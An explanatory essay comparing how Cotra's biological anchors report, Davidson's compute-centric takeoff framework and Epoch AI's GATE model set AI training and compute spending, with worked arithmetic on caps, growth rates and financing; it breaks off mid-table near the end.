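# How Biological Anchors, the Compute-Centric Framework and GATE Set AI Spending

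## What is a spending rule, and why do AI forecasts need one?

A spending rule is the part of an AI forecasting model that sets how much money goes into AI computation or AI research each year. Forecasters need one when they predict AI progress from its inputs, because the main input, computation, is expensive. Developers train a modern AI system by running it through a huge number of examples while computers adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its answers improve. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Systems trained with more computation have tended to perform better, by fairly regular amounts, so forecasters can roughly predict what AI will be able to do from how much computation developers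 can afford.

### The compute identity

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, writes the size of the largest training run as a multiplication:

effective compute = dollars spent on FLOP × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much more each operation achieves with newer training methods than with those of 2020. If a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 takes 10²⁵ with newer methods, each operation now does as much as ten did in 2020. Effective compute is the number of operations that a 2020 method would need to get the same result.

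If each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer with $100 million can buy 10⁸ × 10¹⁸ = 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms are also ten times as efficient as in 2020, the developer's effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. With $1 billion and nothing else changed, it would be 10²⁸ FLOP.

A tenfold improvement in chips' value for money would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in spending, but at a doubling every two and a half years it would take more than eight years. A budget can rise tenfold as soon as somebody agrees to pay, so spending is the term that can change fastest, and past trends are a poor guide to it. Spending also has a hard limit, because five tenfold increases from $1 billion would bring it to $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. A spending rule therefore has to specify how fast the budget grows and where it stops.

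### Three models that need the figure

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020. Cotra wanted to estimate the year in which an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single system whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation the training would take. The middle estimates run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, if training resembles one child growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it resembles all of evolution since the first neurons.

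Spending comes in on the other side of the comparison. As Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains, the forecast date falls where the amount that AI labs are able to spend meets the cost of the training. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put that cost in 2021 at around a million trillion dollars for a brain-sized model and the hardest human tasks, which is far more than the world's total wealth. Cheaper chips and better algorithms bring the cost down every year, and how far it has to fall depends on the budget. (Money may not be enough, of course. Karnofsky notes that training also takes researchers, experiments and some way of giving the system a huge number of tries at the task.)

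Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework builds on Cotra's but forecasts a different quantity, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of it. Davidson's best guess is that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and he simulates how quickly developers would get there. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account of that simulation, traces it to both Cotra's framework and economists' models of automation.

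Epoch AI published *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in 2025. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment rather than taking it as an input. Investment buys computation, which lets AI automate tasks. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* places the model in a debate about, among other things, how much investment AI will attract and when. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours reviewing the paper, thought it better than earlier models, including Davidson's, at representing how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories. Epoch AI warns users not to read the output as its own prediction. It calls the results conditional forecasts and trusts their broad patterns more than their numbers.

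Changing the inputs can change the forecast a lot. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces Cotra's estimates of hardware costs, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend with the median predictions of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. This moves the median date for transformative AI in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090. Spending accounts for only part of that shift, because all three inputs changed.

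### Growth rates, continuous and yearly

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, provided that the rates are continuous ones. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses this to turn the identity into a sum:

growth of effective compute = growth of dollars + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency

In the report's worked example, a weak AI system takes 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute to train, and AGI, an AI able to do virtually all cognitive tasks that people do, takes 10³⁶. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These rates sum to 110%, so effective compute grows a millionfold in about 12.6 years. If spending stayed flat, the sum would be 80%, and the same increase would take a little over 17 years.

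These percentages are continuous growth rates, which are easy to misread as ordinary yearly rates. An ordinary yearly rate of 40% multiplies a quantity by 1.40 each year. A continuous rate of 40% compounds at every instant and multiplies it by e^0.4, or about 1.49. At 3% the two are nearly the same, but the gap is large at the speeds Davidson expects. Davidson's central estimate has spending on the largest training run growing at 97% just after "wake-up", the point at which governments, companies and investors grasp AI's economic potential. As a yearly rate, 97% would mean slightly less than doubling each year, or 7.6 times the starting sum after three years. As a continuous rate, it means growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year, or 18 times the starting sum after three years.

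| Continuous rate | Factor per year | Doubling time | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.25 | 3.2 years | Davidson's estimate for world spending on FLOP after wake-up |
| 28% | 1.32 | 2.5 years | FLOP per dollar in biological anchors |
| 40% | 1.49 | 1.7 years | FLOP per dollar in Davidson's worked example |
| 97% | 2.64 | 8.6 months | Davidson's estimate for the largest run just after wake-up |

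### What counts as AI spending

"AI spending" can mean any of several sums, and some are thousands of times larger than others. Davidson's rough figures for the early 2020s are about $10 million to train PaLM, perhaps $20 billion for the world market in AI chips, $70 billion for research and development (R&D) in the whole semiconductor industry, and $130 billion for that industry's capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as factories. Davidson says these numbers need further work, but even rough figures are enough to show that the growth rate of one is a poor guide to the growth rate of another.

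| Quantity | What it covers | Which model tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | Computation for training one AI model | Biological anchors; the compute-centric framework |
| A company's yearly compute budget | All of one firm's training, experiments and service to customers | None directly |
| World spending on AI chips | Every buyer's purchases in a year | The compute-centric framework, as world spending on FLOP; GATE, within compute investment |
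| R&D spending | Work on better chips and better algorithms | The compute-centric framework; GATE |
| Data-centre capex | Buildings, power supply, cooling and the chips inside | GATE, within compute investment |

The spending rule in biological anchors covers only the largest training run. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Cotra set it by first estimating what companies would pay for a whole project, then applying a ratio between overall spending and spending on computation for the final run.

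Davidson calculates the size of the largest run by multiplying world spending on FLOP by the share of the world's computation that goes into that run. He treats dollars spent on FLOP roughly as a count of chips, and leaves out the higher prices that buyers would pay in a rush. If demand doubled the price of every chip and factories made no more of them, actual spending would double but Davidson's figure would not change. Any comparison between his figure and a company's accounts has to allow for this difference.

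*GATE* divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: compute hardware (chips, chip factories and data centres), hardware R&D, software R&D, and ordinary capital such as machinery. An imaginary planner acting for all households then splits the available computation between training and running AI systems. The training share accumulates into the largest training run. *GATE* sets no separate budget for that run, so its dollar cost has to be calculated afterwards.

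These spending figures also overlap. A chip maker's sales are part of its customers' capex, so adding the two counts the same chips twice. When an AI company rents computers from a cloud provider, the rent counts toward the AI company's yearly budget and the computers count toward the provider's capex.

### Flows and stocks

Spending is a flow, so many dollars in a given year. The chips already installed are a stock, and training runs draw on the stock. *GATE* puts the relation between them in one equation. The stock of compute, Q, counts the FLOP that all existing chips can perform in a year, and it changes according to

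change in Q per year = I × H − δ × Q

where I is the investment that ends up as new chips, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of new chips performs, and δ is depreciation, the rate at which chips fail or fall out of date. The paper takes δ to be about 30% a year. For H it uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark: $30,000 for about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar. Large installations cost more, since they need cooling, power and fast connections between chips.

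An owner of $1 billion worth of such chips has a capacity of 10²⁷ FLOP a year and loses 30% of it annually, so maintaining that capacity costs $300 million a year. If the owner instead spends $1 billion every year, the stock grows towards $3.3 billion worth, the level at which each year's purchases only replace what is lost to depreciation. If yearly spending then doubles to $2 billion, the stock grows by only 30% in the next year. Davidson notes that the world's chip production and chip stock likewise grow at the same pace as long as that pace is constant. When production starts growing faster, the stock lags behind, which slightly slows the model's takeoff.

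The distinction also explains how a company can spend far more on chips than a training run costs. Say a company buys $2.4 billion of chips that last two years and gives all of them to one training run for four months. The run uses up a sixth of the chips' life, so its hardware cost is $400 million, while the company's capex that year is $2.4 billion. In the other twenty months, the company can use the chips for experiments, for serving customers or for the next run.

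"FLOP per dollar" has two meanings here. In the compute identity, it means the total number of operations a dollar buys over the chip's life, while in *GATE* it means operations per year for each dollar of hardware. An H100 that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar and lasts two years therefore yields 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in the identity's sense, before accounting for electricity and idle time.

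### Where the money can come from

A company can pay for a large investment with the revenue left over after running costs, which economists call internal finance. This money comes with no outside conditions, though the company's owners may want it as dividends. A firm that takes in $10 billion and spends $6 billion on staff, rent and electricity has $4 billion left. If it wants $20 billion of chips, it must raise the other $16 billion from outside the firm, which is called external finance.

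The company can sell new shares. It doesn't promise to repay the buyers, so this money can fund a project that may earn nothing for years, but only while investors believe it will eventually make very large profits. Each sale of new shares also leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. If investors lose confidence, this funding can disappear within months, regardless of the state of the technology.

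Lenders, by contrast, receive only the agreed interest if AI succeeds spectacularly and may lose the loan if it fails, so they care about steady income and assets they can seize. AI chips are awkward collateral because they lose value quickly. At 30% depreciation a year, $10 billion of chips is worth about $3.4 billion after three years, so a cautious lender will want the borrower to repay faster, pay a higher interest rate or have a customer on a long contract.

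Governments can fund AI through taxes or borrowing, and they may do it for military or prestige reasons that no private investor would accept. But they answer to legislatures and voters, and AI spending has to compete with pensions, hospitals and the rest of the budget.

Raising $20 billion may be easy for a firm with large profits and impossible for one without them. A forecaster can leave out how an actor would get the money, as Cotra does in her spending rule, and estimate only willingness to spend, which is the most the actor would be ready to pay for a training run.

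## How does biological anchors decide how much will be spent?

Cotra's rule starts the largest training run at $1 billion in 2025, doubles its cost every two and a half years, and caps it at 1% of the yearly output of the largest national economy. Once spending reaches that cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. The rule doesn't depend on how much revenue AI earns or what AI systems can already do, so a forecaster can work out the whole path to 2100 with simple arithmetic.

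### The formula and its inputs

In its simplest form, the rule takes the smaller of two amounts:

largest run in year t = min [ S × 2^((t − 2025)/D) , c × G × (1 + g)^(t − 2025) ]

The expression before the comma is what the run would cost if spending kept doubling, and the expression after it is the cap.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Cost of computation for the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion |
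| D | Time in which that cost doubles | 2.5 years |
| c | Largest share of frontier GDP that can go into one run | 1% |
| G | Frontier GDP in 2025 | about $24 trillion |
| g | Yearly growth of frontier GDP | 3% |

Frontier GDP is Cotra's term for the output of the leading national economy, in practice the United States. The US produced about $21 trillion in 2020, and five years of 3% growth bring that to about $24 trillion, so the cap of 1% is about $240 billion in 2025. These are 2020 dollars, each worth roughly $1.20 at 2025 prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses Cotra's cap as an important threshold and puts it at $233 billion, 1% of US GDP in 2021. At 3% annual growth, that figure becomes about $260 billion in 2025, and spending would reach this higher cap only four months later.

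Published accounts of the rule disagree about the doubling time, D. Epoch AI summarises the rule as a doubling every two years after 2025, and the template spreadsheet that Cotra released also uses two years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 2.5 years, and Cotra, who reviewed that comparison, agreed that 2.5 could stand as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. The template is probably the source of the confusion. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) lists it separately from the sheets that hold her best guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. The template also gives all six of her biological hypotheses equal weight, which her own forecast does not. So 2.5 years better reflects what Cotra believed.

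### Does growth stop suddenly at the cap?

In the formula above, spending doubles every two and a half years until it reaches the cap, then immediately slows to 3% growth a year. Cotra had a more gradual change in mind, in which the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the cap and growth eventually settles at the growth rate of GDP. Accordingly, the spreadsheet labels its doubling time as the one "at start of period", meaning 2025.

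One simple curve with these properties is

largest run = E × C / (E + C)

where E is the cost if spending kept doubling and C is the cap. While E is small, the result is almost exactly E. When E is far above C, the result is almost exactly C. At the moment when the two are equal, the result is half of either, and the doubling time has stretched from 2.5 years to about 4.5. It ends up at 23 years, which is how long an economy growing at 3% takes to double.

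### The path worked by hand

To find the year in which spending reaches a sharp cap, set the two amounts equal. If n is the number of years after 2025, then in billions of dollars

2^(n/2.5) = 240 × 1.03^n

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 0.277n = 5.48 + 0.030n, so n is about 22. Spending reaches the cap around 2047, when the largest run costs about $460 billion. If spending doubles every two years, 0.277 becomes 0.347 and n is about 17, so spending reaches the cap around 2042, when the largest run costs about $400 billion.

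| Year | Doubling every 2 years, sharp cap | Doubling every 2.5 years, sharp cap | Doubling every 2.5 years, gradual slowdown | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn | $240bn |
| 2030 | $5.7bn | $4bn | $3.9bn | $278bn |
| 2035 | $32bn | $16bn | $15bn | $323bn |
| 2040 | $181bn | $64bn | $55bn | $374bn |
| 2045 | $433bn | $256bn | $161bn | $433bn |
| 2050 | $503bn | $503bn | $337bn | $503bn |
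| 2100 | $2,200bn | $2,200bn | $2,200bn | $2,200bn |

The shape of the slowdown makes little difference before 2040 and the most difference in the late 2040s, when the gradual path is several years behind the sharp one. With the curve used here, spending doesn't reach 90% of the cap until around 2056.

Cotra's FLOP per dollar also doubles every 2.5 years, so until spending reaches the cap, bigger budgets and cheaper chips contribute equally to growth in the largest run. At her 2020 figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a $1 billion run in 2025 uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2047, the budget and the FLOP per dollar have each grown about 460-fold, so the run uses about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is close to 10³² FLOP, the middle of the lowest of Cotra's three estimates based on neural networks as powerful as the brain, even before counting any improvement in algorithms.

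From then on, spending contributes about a tenth of the growth in affordable FLOP, and hardware contributes the rest. Cotra also caps hardware: FLOP per dollar can rise to at most 10²⁴, about a million times its 2025 value, and at the assumed pace it gets there in the late 2070s. Her model limits how far algorithms can improve as well. As *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out, only GDP growth then still makes larger runs affordable late in the century. At 3% a year, GDP does not quite double between 2078 and 2100, so the model's probability of transformative AI hardly rises in those decades.

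### Where the $1 billion came from

Cotra's starting figure rests mainly on the pace of spending before 2020. She guessed that the most expensive unreleased model of the time had already cost $2 million to $8 million to train. It would have used two to eight times as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. To reach $1 billion by 2025, the cost of the largest run would have to double about every six months. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she thought this was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google.

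She also expected a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. If costs had kept quadrupling each year, they would have passed $1 billion before the end of 2023, so her figure for 2025 already allowed for some slowing. That allowance was reasonable. A 2018 analysis by OpenAI had reported that the computation used in the largest runs doubled in under four months, but Epoch AI later found this rate too fast, with signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

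Cotra argued that by 2025, excitement about deep learning would let several companies pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run, even if they had only promising research results or very modest earnings. That argument alone supports a few hundred million dollars better than a billion, and in her conservative forecast the 2025 run costs $300 million. Starting there would delay the whole path by a little over four years, so spending would reach the cap around 2052 instead of 2047. After that, the starting figure has no effect, because the cap does not depend on it.

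### From $1 billion to $100 billion

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a training run if it had already spent $1 billion on one and now saw a chance of training a transformative model. That chance, she wrote, "would provide an enormous incentive". Her spending path therefore depends on companies seeing such a chance, and those that expect less from their next model would presumably spend less on it.

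Cotra then estimated how much money such a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tended to have a market value of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought a company might be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a venture like this, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that by about 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

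The final run takes only part of a project's money. The rest goes on salaries, data, training environments and computation for smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run's computation, and settled on $100 billion for a final run in 2040. She described the growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years as a doubling time of about two years. The exact figure is 2.3 years, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. A strict two-year doubling would lead to $181 billion in 2040. The difference could arise because the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the cap, which makes average growth slower than growth at the start.

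The $100 billion is plausible, but the year 2040 is harder to justify. On the 2019 figures alone, a company with $100 billion in cash and a market value of $1 trillion could have put together $200 billion to $600 billion. Dividing by Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 gives a final run of $20 billion to $300 billion, a range that includes $100 billion. So the money for such a run more or less existed when Cotra wrote. She expects it to take until 2040 for companies to grow and for AI to become convincing enough that one of them would risk much of its money on a single project, and cash balances are no guide to how long that takes. A reader who thinks companies could be convinced in eight years has good reason to halve the doubling time while accepting all of Cotra's financial figures.

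### The megaproject precedents

Cotra based her cap on two government projects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, or about 0.3% a year. Apollo cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years, or about 0.9% a year. From these she assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

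Cotra's 1% cap covers only the computation for one run, while the totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo cover everything, so the cap looks cautious beside them. If a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a project whose final run reached the cap would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end of that range is between the Manhattan Project and Apollo. If the project cost more than 3.6 times as much as its final run, it would take a larger share of GDP than Apollo did.

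Somebody would have to pay for the chips up front, which raises the sum further. If a four-month run uses up a sixth of its chips' life, as in the earlier example, a run with $240 billion of hardware costs needs $1.4 trillion worth of chips, or about 6% of US GDP in 2025. Other users could share that cost later.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* applies the same precedents to total investment in computation, not just the largest training run. It defines an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's AI resources, and whose total investment in computation takes a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peak. This seems the fairer use of the history, because the figures for those projects are also totals. The largest run would then get only part of the 1%, and Cotra's cap would be too high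 for a project on the scale of Apollo.

Both precedents show that reaching the 1% cap would take an extraordinary national effort, and the rule assumes that this effort eventually happens. The cap could still be within reach. Both precedents came out of rivalry with a foreign power, and a government that believed a rival was about to build transformative AI might go further than it did for the Moon.

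### Why national GDP and not GWP?

Cotra considered tying the cap to gross world product (GWP), the output of the whole world economy, since companies were becoming more global. Whenever she did this, she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected less coordination across the world than within something the size of a nation. She chose GDP because it offered more reference points. She was unsure about the choice, and thought a more detailed rule could start from the profit a company would expect to capture.

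The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so 1% of frontier GDP is roughly 0.25% of GWP. A cap quoted as 0.25% may therefore be a share of GWP and describe the same $240 billion. A cap of 0.25% of frontier GDP would instead start at $60 billion in 2025, and spending would reach it around 2041, at a little under $100 billion. Spending would reach the 1% cap less than six years later, and from then on the lower cap would make every run four times smaller.

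Tying the spending cap to gross world product (GWP) instead of US GDP has a modest effect on the forecast. If the world economy grew one percentage point faster than the US economy each year, the cap would be about 1.6 times as high after fifty years. That would increase the compute a project could buy by less than Cotra expects from 2.5 years of falling chip prices.

The 3% growth rate matters more. Cotra took it from average US growth over the past few decades and applied it up to 2100. If AI systems short of transformative did much of a country's work, its GDP would probably grow faster than 3% a year, and 1% of that GDP would be a larger sum. Because the rate is fixed, AI's effect on the economy never changes the budget for the next training run.

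### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. But she also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely than when she wrote the report, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* still lists $1 billion as her figure for 2025, so the revision lowered her confidence in the number without replacing it.

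The same update made a much larger change to Cotra's estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy. She had based her price of computation on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2018. Its successor, the A100, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to keep their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. These corrections raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a factor of 9.5. After the update, about $105 million would buy as much computation as her original $1 billion. Even if the largest run in 2025 had cost only her conservative $300 million, it would have used nearly three times as many FLOP as she first forecast.

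### Could a state get more for the same 1%?

One objection to the cap is that a government may be able to get more chips per dollar than a company can. Nvidia has charged around $33,000 for an H100, whose processor is about the size of the one in a consumer graphics card. By one rough guess, Nvidia could break even at about $1,500. If a government pressed Nvidia to sell near cost, or had a domestic manufacturer make similar chips, the same 1% of GDP would buy about 22 times as many. At Cotra's rate of price decline, prices would take about eleven years to fall that far.

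The true gain would be much smaller, because power, cooling and the other costs of a large installation do not fall when Nvidia gives up its profit. If chips make up half the cost of a run, cutting their price to 1/22 of its former level lets the buyer afford about 1.9 times as much computation. If they make up 70%, the buyer can afford about three times as much. Factory capacity also limits the gain. At $1,500 each, $240 billion would buy 160 million chips. Davidson roughly estimates the world market for AI chips in the early 2020s at $20 billion a year, which would buy fewer than 700,000 chips at $30,000 each. Making 160 million would take years of factory building, which the government would also have to pay for.

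The objection also concerns FLOP per dollar, which is a separate input in Cotra's model. A forecaster who accepts the objection should multiply that input by two or three for the years in which a government is buying, and keep the spending rule unchanged.

The rule could be more seriously wrong if a government acted early. Cotra bases her path below the cap on what companies could afford and the cap itself on what governments have done, but the rule does not include a date when a government steps in. If the US spent 1% of its GDP on a single run in 2030, the cost of the largest run would jump from $4 billion to about $278 billion, which Cotra's path does not reach until the mid-2040s.

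## How does the compute-centric framework raise spending after wake-up?

At wake-up, AI spending in Davidson's framework starts growing faster but does not jump. If the largest training run costs $1 billion just before wake-up, it costs $1 billion just after, and from then on its cost grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Wake-up comes when AI systems can do enough of the world's work, so Davidson's spending path depends on what AI can do as well as on the date, while Cotra's depends only on the date.

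In Open Philanthropy's summary of the framework, the share of world GDP spent on computation for the largest training run rises about threefold a year at first, and later doubles roughly every three years. This fits the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, in which people only start to raise their investment at wake-up. Davidson worries, though, that spending on hardware R&D might make a one-time jump as well as grow faster, and his model leaves out such a jump.

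### The 6% trigger

Wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted as before by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computers to run all the copies of the AI that the work needs. Wake-up can come before most companies use the AI, because the threshold depends on what AI could do.

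Open Philanthropy gives 6% as Davidson's current best guess. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post on the main lessons of his report, uses the same figure and equates 6% of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and about half of it pays for human labour. Estimates of AI's yearly revenue at the time ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so AI at wake-up could be worth 30 to 300 times as much. Governments and investors would find that hard to overlook, but this calculation doesn't show why they would notice at $3 trillion rather than at $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

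Davidson has a stronger argument that wake-up will happen at some point. He thinks AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while yearly investment in AI was only in the tens of billions when he wrote. He expects powerful governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to notice this potential by the time AI produces that much, and probably much earlier, when impressive demonstrations show that AI could take over large parts of people's work. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces an online "playground" where anyone can change the model's inputs, including the wake-up threshold.

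Before wake-up, the people and equipment in hardware R&D grow at about 4% a year and the people in software R&D at about 20%. Spending on the largest training run already grows quickly. Davidson expected it to rise from about $10 million for PaLM in 2022 to about $4 billion in 2030, or 75% a year. If wake-up hasn't come by 2030, the largest run in the model grows only as fast as the world's total computation. So a wake-up in the late 2020s raises growth in spending on the largest run only from about 75% to 97% a year, while one in the late 2030s raises it much more.

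### More chips, and a bigger share of them

Davidson multiplies world spending on FLOP by the largest run's share of it, so the cost of that run rises when either one does. Suppose buyers worldwide spend $100 billion a year on computation and the largest run gets 1% of it, or $1 billion. If its developer can get 10% instead, the run costs $10 billion, even if no new chip factories are built. World spending rises more slowly than the share because Davidson expects chip production, not money, to be the limit after wake-up. His central estimates are growth of 22% a year in world spending and 75% a year in the share, which add up to 97% a year for the largest run. Once the share stops rising, spending on the largest run grows by only 22% a year.

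To get the 22%, Davidson asked how quickly the world could expand chip production if it tried about as hard as it could. He used three precedents:

| Precedent | Growth per year | Range Davidson took from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% | TSMC can take staff and customers from its rivals |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | Countries could convert existing factories |
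| Time to build a chip factory, 2 to 5 years | 14–35% | 10–25% | The number of factories may not double in the time it takes to build one |

The midpoints of the three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. Davidson gave little weight to the whole semiconductor industry's 6% annual revenue growth from 2012 to 2020 because weak demand had held it back. He would be surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%. At 40%, world chip production would double every 21 months.

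The TSMC figures are probably the most useful of the three. The company's capital spending grew 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggests it was making more chips and not just charging more for them. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that a firm can raise output by 30% a year for long without hiring faster. The munitions figures are less useful for chips, because nobody can refit a car plant to make advanced processors. The factory figures depend on every existing factory supplying the expertise for a new one, which Davidson calls aggressive. He describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and the 22% is best read as the middle of a wide range.

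Spending growth can also speed up, because spending on the largest run follows GDP in the simulation. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending grows four percentage points faster. Cotra's spending cap does not rise faster when AI speeds up GDP growth.

### How far and how fast can the share rise?

Davidson estimated the room for growth by comparing the largest training run with the largest the world's chips could support. Drew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated for him that the world's separate graphics chips, running without a break, could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Adding the graphics chips built into other devices and the ordinary processors in phones and computers raises this to about 2 × 10²⁹. Davidson took 10% of a year's total as a realistic maximum for one run, which a developer would reach by using 30% of the world's computation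 for four months. This gives a limit of 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known run in mid-2022 had used about 2 × 10²⁴, so the largest run's share of the world's computation could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Developers will use much of that room before wake-up. If the cost of the largest run grows 400-fold by 2030 while world spending on suitable chips grows fivefold, the run's share of that spending grows 80-fold. Davidson therefore expects one to two orders of magnitude to remain after 2030, or one to three if AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks arrives sooner.

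Heavy spending today makes a sudden increase later less likely, because it leaves less room for one. Still, Davidson doesn't conclude that developers should hurry, since very large runs might cause wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years, leaving less time to make it safe.

He is less sure how quickly the share will rise. He estimates that it grew at about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, or tenfold every 18 months, but he based this on OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training runs, and Epoch AI later found that analysis's growth rate too fast. He expects growth to slow to about 75% a year after wake-up, or tenfold in about three years, because developers will have to make far more chips work together on one task. He could also imagine a tenfold increase taking four years. If one big buyer made a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output, he could imagine the share rising a hundredfold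 in a single year, which is close to the sudden jump that his central estimate rules out.

### Spending on research

Davidson has companion rules for the research that makes chips and algorithms better:

| Spending | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Davidson would be surprised outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware R&D | about 4% | 17% | 8–35% |
| Software R&D | about 20% | 25% | 15–40% |

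For hardware, he looked at other periods of rapid R&D growth. US defence R&D grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space R&D grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Between 2016 and 2021, R&D grew 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and 19% at Nvidia, but only 4% to 5% at TSMC. A rate of 17% for the whole industry is ambitious, since it is about what the fast-growing firms achieved.

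For software R&D spending, Davidson started from counts of paper authors in three fields of machine learning. Adjusted for pay, these counts grew 20% to 42% a year between 2012 and 2020. He chose a higher growth rate than for hardware because software R&D was a smaller field and already growing faster. Wake-up raises the rate only from 20% to 25%.

These rates cover human researchers and ordinary equipment. The work that AI systems do multiplies this input. If human investment doubles the input to hardware R&D and AI doubles its effect, the total rises fourfold. After wake-up, the share of the world's effective compute used to run AI systems on software R&D also rises quickly, to a limit of about 20%.

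Davidson's worry about a one-time jump comes from the way his model links research to better chips. FLOP per dollar depends on all the hardware R&D that companies and governments have ever paid for, and

growth of total R&D to date = this year's R&D ÷ total R&D to date

If yearly R&D spending is 5% of cumulative R&D spending and starts to grow at 17% a year, that share passes 10% only after about eight years, according to Open Philanthropy. If yearly spending doubled overnight, the share would reach 10% at once. Davidson's fit to past data gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative R&D spending, so FLOP per dollar would immediately improve at about 50% a year instead of 25%.

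The real gain from such a jump would probably be smaller. Davidson doubts that the field could use that much new money well. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes that new researchers may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work, and that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress because they duplicate each other's efforts. Doubling spending would therefore less than double useful research. Still, some jump seems more likely than none, and leaving it out makes the model's chips improve too slowly in the years just after wake-up.

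### Ceilings and leftover numbers

World spending on FLOP keeps growing until it reaches 10% of GWP, or roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson reasoned that wages take about 60% of GDP today, and that people might pay a similar share for chips once AI does the work of human brains. He reduced this to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because AI's work may bring in less money than people's work does now. If one training run can use at most 10% of the world's computation, the largest run can cost about 1% of GWP, or $1 trillion. That is about four times Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP. The ceiling rarely affects the simulations because they usually reach AGI before any training run is that expensive.

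The *Takeoff speeds report*, which Davidson released as a draft, mixes these figures with older ones. Right after setting the ceiling on world spending at 10% of GWP, he asks why it is 30%. Other numbers in the draft still depend on that 30%, and the summary has newer ones:

| Quantity | Draft report | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
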